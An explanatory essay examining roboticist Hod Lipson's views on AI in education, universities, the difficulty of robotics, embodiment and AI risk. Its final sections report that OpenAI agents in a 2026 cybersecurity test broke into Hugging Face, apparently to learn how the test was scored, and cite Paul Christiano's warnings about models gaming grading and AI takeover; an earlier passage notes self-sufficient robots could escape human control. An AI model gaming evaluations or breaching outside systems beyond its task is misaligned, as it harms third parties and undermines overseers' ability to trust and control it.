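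Lipson's colleagues in the engineering school are trying to measure such effects. *An AI-Enhanced Education* (Elliott, 2025) describes seven teaching projects that the school funded that year. Lauren Heckelmen's group in biomedical engineering planned to add generative AI to some required junior-year courses and use the courses as controls for one another. The computer science department planned to compare different rules on AI use and look for ways to preserve students' grasp of programming fundamentals.

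In several of the funded projects, the AI withholds answers. Nakul Verma's system asks students questions about machine-learning theory. In a chemical engineering course, Chris Chen's team wants students to correct models deliberately weakened to make beginners' mistakes. These designs respond to the possibility that students who are given a finished answer may learn little from it, whereas Lipson relies more on the student's ambition.

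Lipson told Lab to Market Leadership that the most important thing he teaches now is self-confidence. He said that today's graduates will spend careers of 50 years or more telling machines what they want and having them do it, and that if they wait for instructions, "the machines will decide for you". He also told Columbia Engineering (2026) that playing it safe can limit a person's impact. Confidence helps people start ambitious projects, but an engineer who asks a machine for a bridge also has to know enough to notice when the design is unsafe, and confidence without that knowledge would make matters worse.

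### The purpose of a university

Lipson's view of universities changed within weeks in early 2026. When a Financial Times reporter met him in February, he had been using AI to summarize and answer referees' reports on his papers, a task he dislikes. He called the technology "the end of academia".

By March, Lipson had decided that the university was not dead after all. Crowds of students on campus had made him reconsider, and he now expected university to become a search for meaning instead of jobs, a return to a kind of Renaissance model. The March account is the reporter's paraphrase, while the February phrase is Lipson's own.

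The two remarks may concern different parts of academic life. AI can do much of the routine work of publishing papers and still leave students with reasons to gather and study. Lipson's own lab already gives students considerable freedom to decide what is worth making. The March vision also depends on money, because students who need a degree to earn a living cannot treat university mainly as a search for meaning. Lipson assumes that a universal basic income would replace the jobs.

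## Language models, robots and risk

Lipson expects AI to take over office work before manual work. In his May 2023 interview with Columbia Business School, he said that plumbers, electricians, hairdressers, nurses and others who work with their hands were "safe for now", the opposite of what people had tended to expect from automation. He said AI could drive your car tomorrow, but a person would have to fix it when it broke down.

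His reason was that physical AI was "way behind" virtual AI, which works only on a computer. In 2026 he put the contrast more strongly, telling Lab to Market Leadership that the AI part was "basically solved" while work on the body was "decades behind". Even so, he expected researchers to solve physical AI in the early 2030s, and said that when they did, "all bets are off".

Lipson called AI solved while explaining where newcomers can still make a mark. He said a mature technology is hard to break into, whereas the bar in robotics is low. He also said AI still had many issues. He seems to have meant that researchers have found methods that keep improving as they are scaled up, which can be true of systems that still make serious mistakes.

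### Why robots are harder

Lipson gave four reasons why robots are harder than chatbots, one of which is that a robot has to move many parts at the same time. A language model picks one token at a time from perhaps 100,000 options. A robot with 20 motors, each with only ten possible settings, has 10²⁰ possible combinations at every moment. Engineers avoid searching through them all by having the network output a number for each motor, but those numbers still have to be coordinated, because raising an arm shifts the balance of the whole body.

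Robots' mistakes also do more damage than those of a chatbot, which can write a million bad sentences in training without breaking anything. While the Financial Times reporter was visiting the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a $60,000 humanoid robot tipped over and smashed its face on a concrete floor because of human error.

Physical robots also cannot collect data faster than real time. Lipson's 2022 arm needed 8 seconds for each reading of its own shape, so a million readings would have taken about three months. A hundred arms working in parallel could have collected them in a day, but someone would have had to buy and maintain the arms. Simulation is cheaper and can run faster than reality, though a robot that learns in simulation also learns the simulation's errors.

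The last reason is energy. A mobile robot has to carry its power supply, and a bigger battery adds weight. Lipson complained to the Financial Times that after 50,000 years of technology people still can't make decent batteries.

He nevertheless thinks that the methods behind virtual AI will work for robots and "just need" more computing power. Google DeepMind's RoboCat, released in 2023, is some evidence that the methods carry over. According to Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026), it turns camera images and joint positions into tokens, as a language model does with text. A single network could then control several designs of robot arm across more than 250 tasks.

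More computing would help most with coordination and simulation. It would help less with breakages and wouldn't make batteries last longer, although Lipson hopes AI will help design better ones.

He said that "all the curves" pointed to the early 2030s but did not say which curves. In 2023 he had listed several trends that reinforce each other. The computing power a given sum buys doubles about every 18 months, the amount of data doubles every 12 months by some estimates, AI systems grow even faster, and they can now teach one another. With an 18-month doubling time, the same money would buy about ten times as much computing power after five years (2^(60/18) ≈ 10).

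How much that helps a robot depends on how quickly its failure rate falls with training. Suppose a robot fails once in ten attempts and would be useful if it failed once in a thousand. If ten times as much training cuts failures by a factor of ten, the robot needs a hundred times as much training. If ten times as much training only halves failures, it needs more than four million times as much. The robot could plausibly be ready by the early 2030s in the first case, but would need a better method in the second.

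### The hardware objection

"Computation is no longer the bottleneck," Mark Yim, who runs the Modular Robotics Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Financial Times. "Now the hardware is the bottleneck." In 2000 he wrote that modular robots, which can rearrange their own parts, promised to be versatile, affordable and reliable. He told the reporter that they instead can't do anything, are very expensive and break all the time. He was describing an unusually difficult kind of robot, but Lipson's lab builds that kind too.

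One way to judge between them is to test what robots can do with simple hardware and better learning. The roboticist Benjie Holson set a series of household tasks for robots, including spreading peanut butter, turning a sock inside out, using a key and peeling an orange without tools. He chose tasks that he thought current methods couldn't handle, because they seemed to need a sense of force or a hand with many fingers, and he expected some to take a year or more. According to Nautilus, the company Physical Intelligence completed them all in three months in late 2025, using standard cameras and simple pincers with no sense of touch.

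This result supports Lipson's view, since better learning achieved what Holson had thought would require better hands. Holson concluded that useful manipulation might be a problem of collecting data rather than invention. But collecting data is the step most limited by real time, so computing power alone may not be enough. Yim's complaints about price and breakage also remain unresolved.

Doing a task is also easier than doing it reliably. If a chore has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it will finish the chore only about 36% of the time, unless it can recover from its mistakes.

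A result from late July 2026 supports the idea that one set of methods can serve many machines. Rogers (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots* that DeepMind's previous robot software controlled humanoids mostly from the waist up. Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2, controls the legs, torso, arms and fingers together, and works on machines ranging from two-armed research robots to a humanoid called Apollo 2. Robots running it can fetch snacks, change lightbulbs and tie knots, though Rogers adds that robots still struggle with everyday chores.

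Kanishka Rao, an engineer at Google DeepMind, told Rogers that a robot doing a backflip has to understand its own body, while one scrambling eggs has to understand the world. Rao considers scrambling eggs harder. If he is right, the self-models that Lipson has worked on for two decades address the easier part of the problem.

Other specialists give later dates than Lipson or none at all. Michelle Lee, whose company Medra AI is putting robots into science laboratories, told Nautilus that full human dexterity was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, said, "We're not even close." He pointed out that a human hand has about 15,000 sensors and that nobody fully understands how they work together. Lipson's forecast is therefore at the optimistic end. It is reasonable for tasks a robot can do with cameras and a gripper, but much less certain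 for work that depends on a fine sense of touch.

If Lipson is right, manual workers who were "safe for now" in 2023 will be safe for less than a decade. But he said the change would not happen overnight, because construction, dentistry and folding laundry call for different skills. Robots would also have to become cheaper than the people they replace. Even before then, manual workers could be worse off if AI pushed office workers to compete for their jobs.

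### "Never a mind without a body"

Lipson told the Financial Times in February 2026, "In nature, there is never a mind without a body." He could have meant that bodies evolved before minds, that a body is useful to a mind, or that a mind cannot exist without one.

His comments just before the remark best fit the claim about evolution. He said that people and animals learned to heal, reproduce and take care of each other long before they learned to play chess, which he called a luxury. AI has developed in the opposite order. He said that the brains had moved forward and that it was "time for the bodies to catch up".

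He clearly thinks bodies are useful too. In 2023 he described AI without a body as an abstraction, detached from the physical world. Most of what people want done is physical, which is a reason to build robots, but it doesn't show that a body would improve a machine's thinking.

Lipson's words don't support the claim that a mind needs a body. If artificial brains have got ahead of their bodies, they have evidently made progress without them. Nor would the claim follow from the fact that every animal with a mind has a body. Every such animal also eats, but few people would conclude that a machine has to eat before it can think. Bongard's view that consciousness has an essentially bodily side comes closer to the claim, but it concerns consciousness rather than the order in which abilities develop, which was Lipson's subject.

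In the same article, Judah Goldfeder, a member of Lipson's lab, said that "an LLM has never seen the world," though it might have read billions of descriptions of it. This is true of models trained only on text, but less true of those that also learn from images, such as Gemini, which Google DeepMind now uses to control robots with cameras.

It is also unclear how much a text-only model misses. A person can learn a lot about Antarctica from books, but they have at least felt cold. Goldfeder's remark identifies something missing from the model's training but does not establish what the model cannot learn as a result.

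### Another species

Lipson told Quanta Magazine in 2019 that he wanted to meet an alien species in his lifetime, meaning something intelligent but not human. By 2023 he thought one was arriving. He told Columbia Business School that people were about to collaborate with "another creative species" that thinks about problems differently, though they imagine that AI is competing with them. He expected an ecosystem of such AIs, which might help design spaceships or solve climate change.

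The comparison conveys how unfamiliar an AI's solutions may be, but it is a weak argument that people and AI will cooperate, because species also compete and some prey on others. Cooperation depends on whether an AI's goals are compatible with people's, which has little to do with how creative the AI is.

Lipson uses the word "species" more literally when he talks about robots. He imagines thousands of types, with a billion of each, and worries about their care. In March 2026 he told the Financial Times that people were creating a new species without the infrastructure to look after it, which he compared to "creating a billion people but not creating the hospitals". In response, his lab is building robots that can repair, enlarge and eventually reproduce themselves using parts from other robots. In a test that spring, a set of motorized triangles crawled together, formed a snake and folded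 into two separate pyramids. Sylvester Zhang, the student who ran the test, had charged their batteries and laid them out by hand.

Robots that look after themselves would solve the maintenance problem, but they would also take away a means of control. People can stop a robot that depends on them for parts and power by withholding these, but that may not work on a robot that can find its own.

### Steering

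Lipson told Columbia Business School that the benefits of AI "far outweigh the risks", though people had to be aware of the risks and work to reduce them. His immediate concerns were how to make AI systems less biased than their training data and how to manage several AIs working together. He didn't consider these problems solved, but he was encouraged that ChatGPT's answers had become more appropriate within a few months. He said the long-term question was "what people will use AI to do to other people", and gave warfare and hacking as examples.

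He therefore puts the responsibility on people. Evarts and Nisselson titled their December 2023 interview with him *Don't Fear: Steer!*, and he told People Matters that AI is like a car with a powerful engine but no destination. He called AI "pure horsepower" that people had only just discovered, and said it was up to them to choose where to drive.

In the same conversation he advised people who want an AI to surprise them to stop telling it exactly what to do. Someone could follow both pieces of advice by choosing the destination and letting the AI find the route. That works only if the AI is heading for the destination the person has in mind and avoids routes the person would forbid. The car comparison leaves out this difficulty because a car has no aims of its own, so his comparison with a species, which does have aims, fits better.

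In one much darker-sounding remark, Lipson told the presenter Emily Chang that "AI will kill us with love". Columbia Engineering's *Roboticist Hod Lipson Featured in New Bloomberg Docuseries* (2024) quotes the line but gives none of the surrounding conversation. Recall's *What Happens When Robots Don’t Need Us Anymore?* (2024), a machine-generated summary of the episode, omits it and rarely identifies the speakers.

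One passage in the summary warns that if robots' bodies caught up with their intellect, society might no longer need people, many of whom need a purpose. The next describes a robot building block that absorbs material from its surroundings, which sounds like Lipson's own project, so he may have been speaking in both. If so, he could have meant that machines will be so helpful that people have nothing left to do. But the episode also discusses people becoming attached to robots with expressive faces, which would give "love" a different meaning. The line alone is poor evidence that he expects AI to wipe out humanity.

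Lipson's emphasis on human misuse leaves out harm that nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Hacking was one of Lipson's two examples, but he meant people using AI to hack each other. In this case, OpenAI had set the agents a task, and their approach harmed an outsider. People were still responsible for running the test and failing to contain it, but preventing a repeat would take more than stopping malicious users. Lipson's concern about managing several AIs together is closer to what went wrong, though in 2023 he treated it as one of many problems that were getting attention.

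Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, goes much further. In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading, which in Lipson's comparison would be a fault in the steering itself.

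Christiano's three years would also end in late 2029, before Lipson expects anyone to solve physical AI. Lipson says all bets will be off once machines can act in the physical world, but the break-in showed that software agents can already do damage through computers. Human misuse is therefore too narrow a description of the long-term risk, though the break-in doesn't establish that a takeover is likely, let alone within three years.

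Lipson has made no known comment on the break-in or on Christiano's warning. His fullest remarks on risk date from May 2023, when the best-known AI was a chatbot that answered questions. His November 2026 interview with Columbia Engineering came out after the break-in, but its published introduction does not mention the incident.
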